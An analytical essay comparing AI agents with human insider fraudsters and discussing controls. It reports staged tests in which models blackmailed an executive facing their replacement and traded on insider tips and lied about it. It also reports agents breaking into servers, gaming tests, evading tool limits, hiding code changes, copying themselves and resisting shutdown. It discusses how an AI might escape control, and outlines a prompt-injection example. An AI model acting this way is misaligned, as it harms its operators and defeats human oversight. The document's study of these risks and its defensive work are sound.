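METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also examines whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. This conclusion does not mean that any agents actually started one.

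METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a priority. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions, all of which an insider would need to keep a long-term secret.

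METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from this exercise without the public finding out, and that those that stayed could remove or anonymise their private information. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, seldom contested their redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. The companies had no right, however, to approve the report itself.

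The OpenAI agents of July resembled a small rogue deployment in that hundreds of them worked for days on a project nobody had assigned. But they ran inside tests that OpenAI had started and could end. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down.

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In October it published a narrower study that covered only Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. The spring exercise is therefore stronger evidence,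 but the companies now have more advanced models than the ones it describes.

### Staged tests

Staged tests let researchers repeat the same temptation many times and change one detail at a time. In an early example published in 2023, Apollo Research had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, play a trader at a fictional firm that badly needed better results. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that the firm's managers disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip anyway and gave its manager a false reason for the trade. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

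Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several developers control of e-mail at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model learned from the e-mails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In another version, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

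The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no similar behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. A low rate of misconduct in a staged test may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test.

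METR gave staged demonstrations little weight in its assessment. That seems reasonable for judging how often agents misbehave at work, since researchers designed these scenarios to make misconduct tempting. The models tested are also old, so their rates of misconduct are a poor guide to current agents. The experiments are better evidence that a model can deceive the firm that runs it without being told to.

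### Were the agents just overeager?

The models in Anthropic's simulation seemed to act to keep their position, but the agents in real incidents mostly seemed to be trying to finish their tasks or look as if they had. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to do this. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. On this reading, the agents were overeager and pursued their assigned goals while ignoring the limits on how to reach them.

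Much of the evidence from Hugging Face fits. The agents that caused the trouble usually had tasks they could not solve, and they reasoned about them at enormous length. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. After the incident, it measured how often its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. An agent with a settled aim of its own would be less likely to change its behavior so much with its instructions, unless it was hiding that aim.

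The group's behaviour is harder to explain as overeagerness. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might help the others. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. OpenAI thinks this came from training in which agents learned to work in teams. The group was still mainly trying to cheat on the test, so the agents had not moved far from the assigned goal, but they had begun to gather resources without knowing exactly how they would use them.

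The ROME incident is the clearest exception, because mining cryptocurrency did not help the agent with any of its tasks. It also has the least published detail about what the agent was trying to do.

Moody objects to calling any of these agents "rogue", a word that makes software sound like a person and, in his view, obscures more important issues. A US Senate subcommittee used the word in the title of a hearing that September, where METR's president testified about the incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Moody's point about the word is compatible with Cotra's assessment, because an agent can break into 41 servers without a disloyal motive.

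If overeagerness is the main cause, agents should misbehave less when they have an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping.

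## How closely does an AI agent resemble a dishonest employee?

A firm suffers the same harm whether a clerk or an AI agent sends its secret file to a competitor. Pistillo and colleagues rely largely on this kind of equivalence when they call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They adopt the definition of insider risk in US government policy, under which an insider has authorised access to something valuable and uses that access in a way that can damage national security, whether or not they mean to. They then match behaviour that researchers have seen in AI models to the official categories. For example, a model that secretly reports its user to outsiders might count as a leaker, and one that copies itself to another computer might count as a thief.

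The claim is hard to dispute on that definition, because it covers only access and harm. It leaves out what the human insiders wanted and what they could still do once they were discovered. The memorandum's conclusion also overreaches by describing AI models themselves, and not only the risk from them, as functionally indistinguishable from human personnel.

Much of the evidence of misbehaviour in the memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues comes from staged tests, and they accept that a model that misbehaves in a test will not necessarily do so in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail test was to give policymakers results that were "visceral enough to land with people". The break-in at Hugging Face, a month after the memorandum, is better evidence that agents will misuse real access.

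Martin and Mercer are more cautious. They think people and AI systems differ profoundly, but that security staff can describe both with the same six variables: intentionality, outside influence, covertness, timing, access and competence. They treat the likeness as an analogy that can suggest useful ideas even where the underlying causes differ. They also acknowledge weaknesses in the analogy, such as that a court can punish a person, but nobody has settled who is responsible for what an AI system does. Their approach is the better starting point because it allows the comparison to hold on some points and fail on others, although some of what they wrote in March 2025 is now outdated.

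### What the host supplies

Nick Leeson used Barings' money and Rita Crundwell used Dixon's bank accounts, but both could think and act without their employers. An AI agent runs on computers that its host supplies or rents, so it can do nothing once they are off. Agents also have little direct control over physical objects, as Martin and Mercer point out.

On the other hand, an agent can get far more access, and sooner. Iguchi and Crundwell built trust over decades. A firm may give an agent wide access on its first day because the firm trusts the developer, and thousands of other firms may have made the same decision about the same model. Employees tend to collect access rights as they change jobs, because nobody cancels the old ones. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI could speed this up by telling a systems manager that it cannot do its work without more access. The manager would often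 have no reason to doubt the claim.

An agent can also start with inside knowledge. Jérôme Kerviel worked for years in Société Générale's middle office, where he learned how the bank checked trades. Pistillo and colleagues count this kind of knowledge as a form of access, and note that developers have reportedly used US Department of War data to further train a model.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview covers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems. An agent is probably more dangerous than an employee in the same job while it is running, because of what the host supplies. It depends on the host's computers, but this makes it less dangerous only after somebody has decided to stop it.

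### Where an agent's aims come from

Leeson was afraid of discovery, and Crundwell wanted money for her horses. An AI agent has no mortgage or family to support, and its aims come from its training. Developers train the underlying model first on text that includes many stories about AIs, and then with rewards for the behaviour they want.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in the staged test. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so it taught the model little about how to behave when it controlled a company's e-mail. They think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from text, treating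 the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AIs in such stories often do. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Martin and Mercer thought an AI was unlikely to turn hostile just because its owner planned to retire it, since current models are not self-aware. The blackmail results count against that prediction, but not necessarily against their reason for it. A model can send an executive a real threat while playing the part of a threatened AI, without resenting anything.

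Pressure may also affect models and people in similar ways. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity inside an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "desperation". This activity rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. The finding makes fear a less clear-cut difference between the trader and the agent, though it is not evidence that the model felt anything.

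An agent is less dangerous for having no debts or greed, but copies of a model share whatever flaws its training left. If 1 in 100 traders would hide a loss under pressure, a bank with 100 traders should expect to employ one who would. If the bank instead runs 100 copies of a model that tends to hide losses under pressure, all 100 share that tendency, and one bad week in the markets could lead many of them to act on it.

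Outsiders can also redirect an agent in the middle of a job, usually faster than they could corrupt a trader. Martin and Mercer give the example of an attacker who slips in text telling the agent to forget its instructions and hand over senior managers' salary details.

### Trader or embezzler?

In most of the known incidents, the agent was trying to produce a result somebody had asked for, which makes it more like a rogue trader than an embezzler. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives milder examples. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Kerviel's trading can fairly be called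 reckless, and in the more serious cases, where Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

The likeness is imperfect. A trader breaks the rules in the hope of a bonus or to hide a loss, whereas a deployed agent usually has nothing to gain from finishing the task. It keeps doing the kinds of things that were rewarded during training. The closest human motive is habit, which was also the best explanation for Kerviel's last bet.

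Anthropic has published case studies of models that went against the user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. The misconduct included altering records and hiding a change to code. This behaviour is disloyal, unlike overeagerness, but it differs from embezzlement because the models were not enriching themselves.

An AI agent's resemblance to a rogue trader should not reassure firms much. The embezzler Rita Crundwell stole $54 million in just over two decades, while the trader Jérôme Kerviel lost more than 100 times as much within a month. Similarly, an agent that is trying to help and has the authority to spend could do more damage than one that quietly diverts a little computing power.

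### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

A developer can retrain a model, whereas a bank can do little about a trader's character, but it is hard to know whether the improvement will hold in situations the training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

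| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15 |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 | 3 |
| A larger set of the reasoned examples | 85 | 1 |
| Conversations advising people about ethical dilemmas | 3 | 1 or less |

The advice conversations looked least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet training on them worked as well as training on a set of close imitations of the tests 28 times the size, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on close imitations can hide a problem, much as an employee can pass an ethics exam by memorising the answers. Anthropic had used such imitations to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar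 situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Other results are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and that improvements from such documents survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment with a different model and different documents. The model scored about the same in realistic chats and agent tasks whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs or badly behaved ones. OpenAI calls its results early, and the two companies' methods differ enough that both could be right.

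In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the researchers did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. This gap is important because developers use such training to make agents better at their work.

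Lindsey (2026), whose team studies the inner workings of models, is more pessimistic about Anthropic's experience as a whole. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this in December, seven months after the study by Kutasov and colleagues and after a year of real incidents. The experiments are good evidence that developers can fix a failure they already know about, but Lindsey's assessment is a better guide to the failures they have not thought of.

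In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Developers have more influence over an agent's motives than a bank has over a trader's, which should make agents less dangerous. But developers cannot be sure how an agent will respond to a new temptation. Employers have the same problem with people. The embezzlers Donald Cressey interviewed had all taken their jobs in good faith.

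### Would a more capable agent be more dangerous?

Kerviel spent two and a half years entering false trades and answering questions about them. An agent could write the same entries in minutes and check that they were consistent. Martin and Mercer add that an agent's training data probably includes every known insider case. But METR found agents much weaker at stealth and strategic judgment than at software work, so an agent is probably still worse than a skilled fraudster at keeping a secret for a long time.

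This makes agents less dangerous for now, but they are improving quickly. Whether greater ability would make them harder to control is partly a question about the principal–agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to act in your interest. Suppose a shop owner could hire a manager for £50,000 if the owner could watch the manager work. Because the owner can't, they have to add a £10,000 bonus to make honest effort worthwhile for the manager. Economists call this extra pay an agency rent.

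The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on this problem gives no reason to expect disaster from smarter agents. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, and people gradually lose control. Hanson expects the losses from imperfect agents to grow roughly in line with the value of their work. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide information or coordinate, but have not found that more intelligent agents are harder to manage. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse with smarter ones.

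One reply is that the losses are modest partly because most of the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and is unsure only which one the agent will take. In such a model of Barings, head office would know that hidden error accounts were possible and would be unsure only whether Leeson had one. The model could not represent an agent causing harm in a way the principal had not foreseen, which is what many people fear from AI. Economists have also rarely studied principals who reason less well than their agents.

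Hanson replies that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that anyone who thinks unaware principals are important should model them. This is fair, but such a model might not teach much, because its result would depend mostly on which harmful actions its author chose to include.

Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce contracts, so they fit the case of the young monarch poorly. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483, and within three months his protector had taken the throne as Richard III. No court could overrule Richard. The case suggests that the modest losses in economists' models depend on somebody being able to punish the agent. It does not prove that a large gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, because adult rulers have also lost their thrones to ministers.

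Christiano thinks things could go wrong even if AI agents never earn unusually large rents. An employee could save ordinary bonuses for years and then use them to take over the firm, and the models would include the bonuses but not the takeover.

Others have also used principal-agent theory to analyse the risks from AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies both the economic theory and the common law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents combine two classic difficulties, hidden information and goals that differ from the principal's. It adds that economists had already defined some forms of deception that AI researchers have recently named.

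Hanson's factors are more useful for judging AI agents than the general conclusion about intelligence. Agents are worse than employees at hiding their actions, because they normally leave transcripts, but they can coordinate very easily. Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, but OpenAI's agents were sharing a message board a year later. The human cases partly support Hanson, since Leeson and Crundwell relied more on their employers' inattention than on exceptional intelligence. But their cases are less reassuring about an agent that can find weaknesses its employer does not know about.

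### The need to grow

Leeson had to keep raising his bets to win back what he had lost, and the exchange kept demanding cash. Most AI agents have no losses like these to cover. An agent that fakes one test result may have to fake the next one to match, but the need to do so normally ends when the task does.

Hidden copies of an agent would cost the host money, but the cost need not rise over time. Copies running on 100 processors at $2 an hour each would cost $4,800 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. For a company that spends billions on computing, this is a far smaller share of the budget than Crundwell took from Dixon. Agents are therefore less likely than traders to cause a sudden, ruinous loss, but a small scheme could last longer because there would be no growing loss to expose it.

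An AI system might still have reasons to expand. In a passage Hanson quotes, Christiano argues that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence. A group of agents can also grow simply because joining it is useful, as happened on OpenAI's message board. If a trader tried to recruit hundreds of colleagues, one of them would probably report it.

### What happens after exposure

The human insiders got their power from the host institution, and they lost it when the host or the authorities took it back. Even Truong My Lan, who had controlled a whole bank, lost hers. The financial losses remained, but none of the insiders could keep using the institution's money.

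AI companies have also been able to withdraw their agents' power. OpenAI ended the tests in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after its own incidents and briefly paused its in-house tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Switching off an agent is quicker than prosecuting a comptroller, and a developer that finds a flaw in one copy can try to correct it in all of them. But while a French court barred Kerviel from the financial markets for life, an AI developer has a strong reason to put its model back to work because the model is its product.

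To keep its power after exposure, an AI system would need resources that its host could not take back. It could keep a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on computers outside the host's control, but it would have to keep those computers running and avoid the people searching for it. Without such a copy, it would need either control over whoever decided whether to switch it off, or a host that depended on it too much to do so. Daiwa's managers briefly depended on Iguchi in a similar way after he confessed.

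A resentful former employee can keep causing harm after being dismissed. Martin and Mercer doubted that an AI could do the same after its removal, and they are right about a model that exists only on the host's computers. But a model that had copied itself elsewhere could carry on after the host deleted the original, and Pistillo and colleagues report that models have shown early forms of copying themselves in research settings. Once caught, an AI is therefore less of a problem for the host than an employee if the host controls every copy, but potentially much more of one if it does not.

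The fraud cases cannot show how likely an AI system is to escape in this way. Leeson could not copy himself to another bank, and the police and courts that dealt with these insiders did not depend on the host institutions. Richard III is a closer parallel because he kept power he was supposed to hold for someone else. But he needed soldiers and nobles to obey him, and he lost the throne and his life in 1485 when some of them turned against him. An AI system that could run and maintain its own copies might not need anyone to obey it.

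## Would the checks that catch human insiders catch AI ones?

Separation of duties works on people partly because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and looking for one is risky. If a clerk asks the colleague who releases payments to help fake an invoice, the colleague may report it to the manager the same day. Honest colleagues also have different training and work experience, so one may spot what another has missed.

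Two copies of one AI model differ much less than two people do. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI agent, Claudius, that ran a small shop in the company's offices and gave customers too many discounts. Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents were also ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic thought Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the two ran on the same model.

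Dividing the work did help when the second agent had a different job. An agent that only designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise was more successful than the chief executive. Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price also worked well. The models are now old and the customers were mostly colleagues having fun, so the shop is better evidence of how a weak supervisor fails than of how often one would fail today.

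### What a second AI opinion is worth

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

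In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise it above 2.6. The corresponding figure for the human annotators was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all have been wrong together.

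The same arithmetic applies to an invoice that needs two approvals. Suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of false invoices. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product labels for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If misses on invoices were correlated to the same degree, the results would be:

| The two checkers | Correlation | False invoices that both miss (%) |
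|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0 |
| Different model families | 0.34 | 4.1 |
| Same model family | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Identical in every judgement | 1 | 10.0 |

A second AI checker is still worth having in this example, but it lets through four to six times as many false invoices as an independent checker would. Firms may also pick the worse of the two AI options. In automated research, the reviewing model usually comes from the same family as the model that did the work, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

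Using another company's model as a reviewer helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that produced the work caught 42.7 per cent of them, and replacing one of those reviews with a different model's raised this to 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is more discouraging. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven accepted at least 77 per cent of the wrong ones, and the other three rejected at least 41 per cent of the correct ones.

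These studies measure honest mistakes, so they don't show how often two copies of a model would both go along with a fraud. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face found hundreds of willing partners and only a few that refused.

The other half of separation of duties, restricting what each party can do, transfers much better to AI agents. A firm can give the agent that orders goods no means of paying for them, which limits the agent whatever its motives. This is also cheaper than it was at Barings, where managers thought there was too little work in Singapore for a full-time risk manager, because a second agent doesn't need a full day's work to justify its cost. For large payments, though, a person should probably give the second approval.

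### Reconciliation and fuller logs

Reconciliation depends less on who does the checking. If a company's books show a £40,000 payment to a supplier and the supplier's statement doesn't, the records disagree whether a clerk or an agent made the entry. Software can also compare every line every day, which would have made concealment harder for Jérôme Kerviel, who only had to remove his false provisions by the end of the month.

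The check failed at Daiwa because Toshihide Iguchi's own department supplied the outside bank's statements. An agent that makes payments should therefore not also collect the bank statements, an old rule that is no harder to follow with AI.

AI agents are at a disadvantage as fraudsters because they normally leave a record of every step, whereas Société Générale's inspectors had to reconstruct Kerviel's scheme from trading records and old e-mails. But an agent's explanation of what it did is less reliable than the list of its actions. In *Artificial Insider*, a 2026 note in Georgetown's *American Criminal Law Review Online*, Manabat discusses Apollo Research's test in which GPT-4 traded on a tip about a merger. The researchers knew which trade to examine because they had planted the tip, but a bank's supervisors wouldn't know there had been one. Manabat adds that neither asking the agent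 to show its reasoning nor asking it directly whether it had used inside information would always reveal the offence.

Logs are also only useful if somebody reads them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed AI agents to read their logs, which raises the problem of shared blind spots again. A firm can reduce this problem by giving agents work whose results it can check without the log. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (spinellis.gr), which uses Nick Leeson as an example of bad delegation, advises against delegating a task if the manager can't evaluate the result or if nobody could detect and correct a failure in time.

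### Compulsory leave

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) tells US banks to keep staff in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds need constant attention from the person committing them. The Federal Reserve issued it after "significant trading losses caused by illegal activities". The guidance named no cases, but Daiwa had revealed Iguchi's losses 15 months earlier.

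The Federal Reserve considers it most important that another employee process the absent person's daily work, since this brings unusual activity to light. The absence alone would not expose much. It must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The bank must also cut off remote access, and colleagues should not carry out the absent employee's instructions. Banks can instead rotate staff between jobs, which may suit small banks better.

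The length of a trader's leave matters. If a colleague had run Kerviel's trading book for two weeks, the back office would probably have asked other firms to confirm some of his fictitious trades in that time.

No law or Federal Reserve regulation requires the two-week leave, according to BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?*. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, recommends the same two weeks in its handbook for examiners. If a bank's policy differs, examiners should encourage its directors to review the policy and any exceptions every year, according to BankersOnline's *Bankers' Time Off*.

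AI agents don't take holidays or fall ill, so a firm that relies on them loses the kind of absence that exposed Rita Crundwell. But the firm can take an agent off a job at any moment without warning, so the agent need not get a chance to delay its removal or prepare for it. Kerviel, by contrast, could cite his father's death to avoid taking leave, and an employee who knows the dates of their leave can hide evidence beforehand.

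McCallum, who coined the term "Rogue Operator Threat", proposes several equivalents of the trading-floor rules. A company could periodically clear an agent's memory, so that it doesn't build up too many habits of its own, or bring in a new agent to continue the work. It could require human approval for more than, say, 10 orders an hour. People should also cross-check everything the agent does.

Clearing the agent's memory is the weakest substitute for leave. It could interrupt a scheme that depended on the agent remembering what it had done, but the same model would return to the same task under the same pressure. If the misconduct came from the model's training, it may well start again. The agent's false records would also remain in the company's files, and the agent might now treat them as true. The company should at least keep a copy of the old memory, because an investigator would want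 it as evidence.

Bringing in a new agent is closer to what the Federal Reserve intended, if the new agent really differs from the old one. Another copy of the same model might treat its predecessor's work as normal. A model from a different developer would be better, and a person who knows the business would be better still. The replacement should also start from the bank statements and suppliers' accounts, not from the old agent's notes. Crundwell's stand-in found the secret account because she asked for all the bank statements.

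Requiring human approval above a threshold limits how fast an agent can do damage, but only if the threshold applies to the right quantity. If the threshold is 10 orders an hour, an agent that works around the clock can place 240 orders a day without approval. At $5,000 each, those orders total $1.2 million a day. A limit on total value would catch this, though people would still need to check some of the orders below it. At Macquarie, Travis Klein knew the threshold above which backdated trades would be questioned and kept their combined effect below it.

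Manabat would go further and require a person to approve every action that an AI system selects. Spending two minutes checking each of the 240 orders would fill an eight-hour day. Few firms will buy an agent and then pay someone full-time to watch it, and a person who approves hundreds of routine orders may stop reading them. Requiring approval makes more sense for rare, large decisions.

McCallum proposes these measures in a short article without testing them, and admits that they would not stop an agent from making mistakes. The measures should make it harder for mistakes to grow unnoticed, and banks can expect no more than that from compulsory leave.

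### Who would report an AI agent?

Tips, mostly from employees, expose more occupational frauds than any other method. An employee can notice that a colleague's explanation makes no sense, worry about it at home and tell someone, even if checking that colleague's work isn't part of their job.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents in teams are worse than single agents at this kind of unassigned checking. In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Catching that many cases in the test group would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose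 between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team in which a project manager divided it among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender and had to balance readership against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that experiment, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team.

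The transcripts suggest a reason. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it or left it to another agent, which social scientists call diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, discovering the harm and trying to fix it accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis experiment, but only 16 per cent in the news experiment, where the result could have been due to chance.

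Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat did not reliably help either. In the sepsis experiment, telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility was also ineffective. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent, and brought teams of most models in the news experiment close to it.

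Barings had a similar problem, since each of Leeson's managers could believe that another was supervising him. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative agents, none of which was hiding anything. Their study is about agents overlooking a shared problem, and does not show whether an agent would report a dishonest colleague. The best evidence on that is still the Hugging Face attack, in which a handful of agents considered alerting a human but none did.

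Suppose a finance office of ten people becomes one person and nine agents. The office has lost nine people who might have reported a fraud, and the remaining employee may see only summaries that the agents prepared. Suppliers and customers can still complain, but only about things that affect them. Crundwell put the money for her false invoices into her own account, so no supplier was waiting for it.

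Agents could in principle be better informants than junior staff. They have no career to protect, unlike the staff at Saigon Commercial Bank who worked under Truong My Lan's appointees. A firm would have to make reporting an explicit part of an agent's job and name a person to receive reports, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the agents' results. Until there is better evidence that agents will use such a channel, a firm that replaces most of a department with agents should assume it has lost most of the tips that department would have provided.

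### Punishment and who gets the blame

Punishment deters some people from fraud and removes others from the jobs in which they committed it. Switching off an AI agent removes it at once, but the threat of punishment deters it much less. Manabat argues that people face shame, lawsuits and prison, while an AI system can't go to prison or pay a penalty. Martin and Mercer think it is not obvious to a language model, as it is to most people, that doing what managers want is a good way to keep a job.

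Threatening to replace a model could backfire, since that threat prompted models to attempt blackmail in Anthropic's staged tests. The contrast with human traders is limited, though, because prison is also a weak deterrent to a trader who has already falsified the books.

If an AI system can't be deterred, the law has to deter the people who build and use it. Manabat's note examines how US law would do this if an AI agent traded on inside information, though no real case was known when the note appeared. No US statute or regulation on insider trading deals specifically with AI. In June 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, withdrew proposed rules on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers use predictive software, including AI.

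Older oversight duties still apply. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, requires them to supervise their trading, including trading by AI systems. Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a serious risk, but under the law of Delaware, where more than half of listed US companies are incorporated, such claims rarely get past the early stages.

The law is less clear on how to treat an agent that hacked into a company for the information. In 2008, a trial court considered the case of a human hacker who had read a healthcare company's unpublished results and bet on its shares within the hour. It found no liability because the hacker owed nobody a duty of loyalty, but an appeal court revived the case. Manabat expects some liability under securities law if an AI system did the same, but doubts that the regulator would bring it as an ordinary insider-trading case.

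Manabat mainly recommends that financial firms adopt a written policy on AI and insider trading and frequently audit what their systems do. Manabat concedes that nobody can count the offences such policies prevent. A policy can also be used against the people it covers. In one recent case, a court relied partly on a company's insider-trading policy to find that an employee might have broken a duty by trading in another firm's shares. A policy on AI could similarly help regulators pursue the staff who direct an agent.

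California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Companies can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that talk of AI "going rogue" suits technology companies because it draws attention away from human responsibility.

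The California law is most useful to outsiders harmed by a company's agent, but in the trading scandals the main victim was usually the employer. An employer that lost money through an AI agent could try to sue the developer. The developer could not blame the agent's autonomy, but it could argue that the employer gave the agent too much access and too little supervision. A similar argument reduced the damages that Barings' former auditors had to pay.
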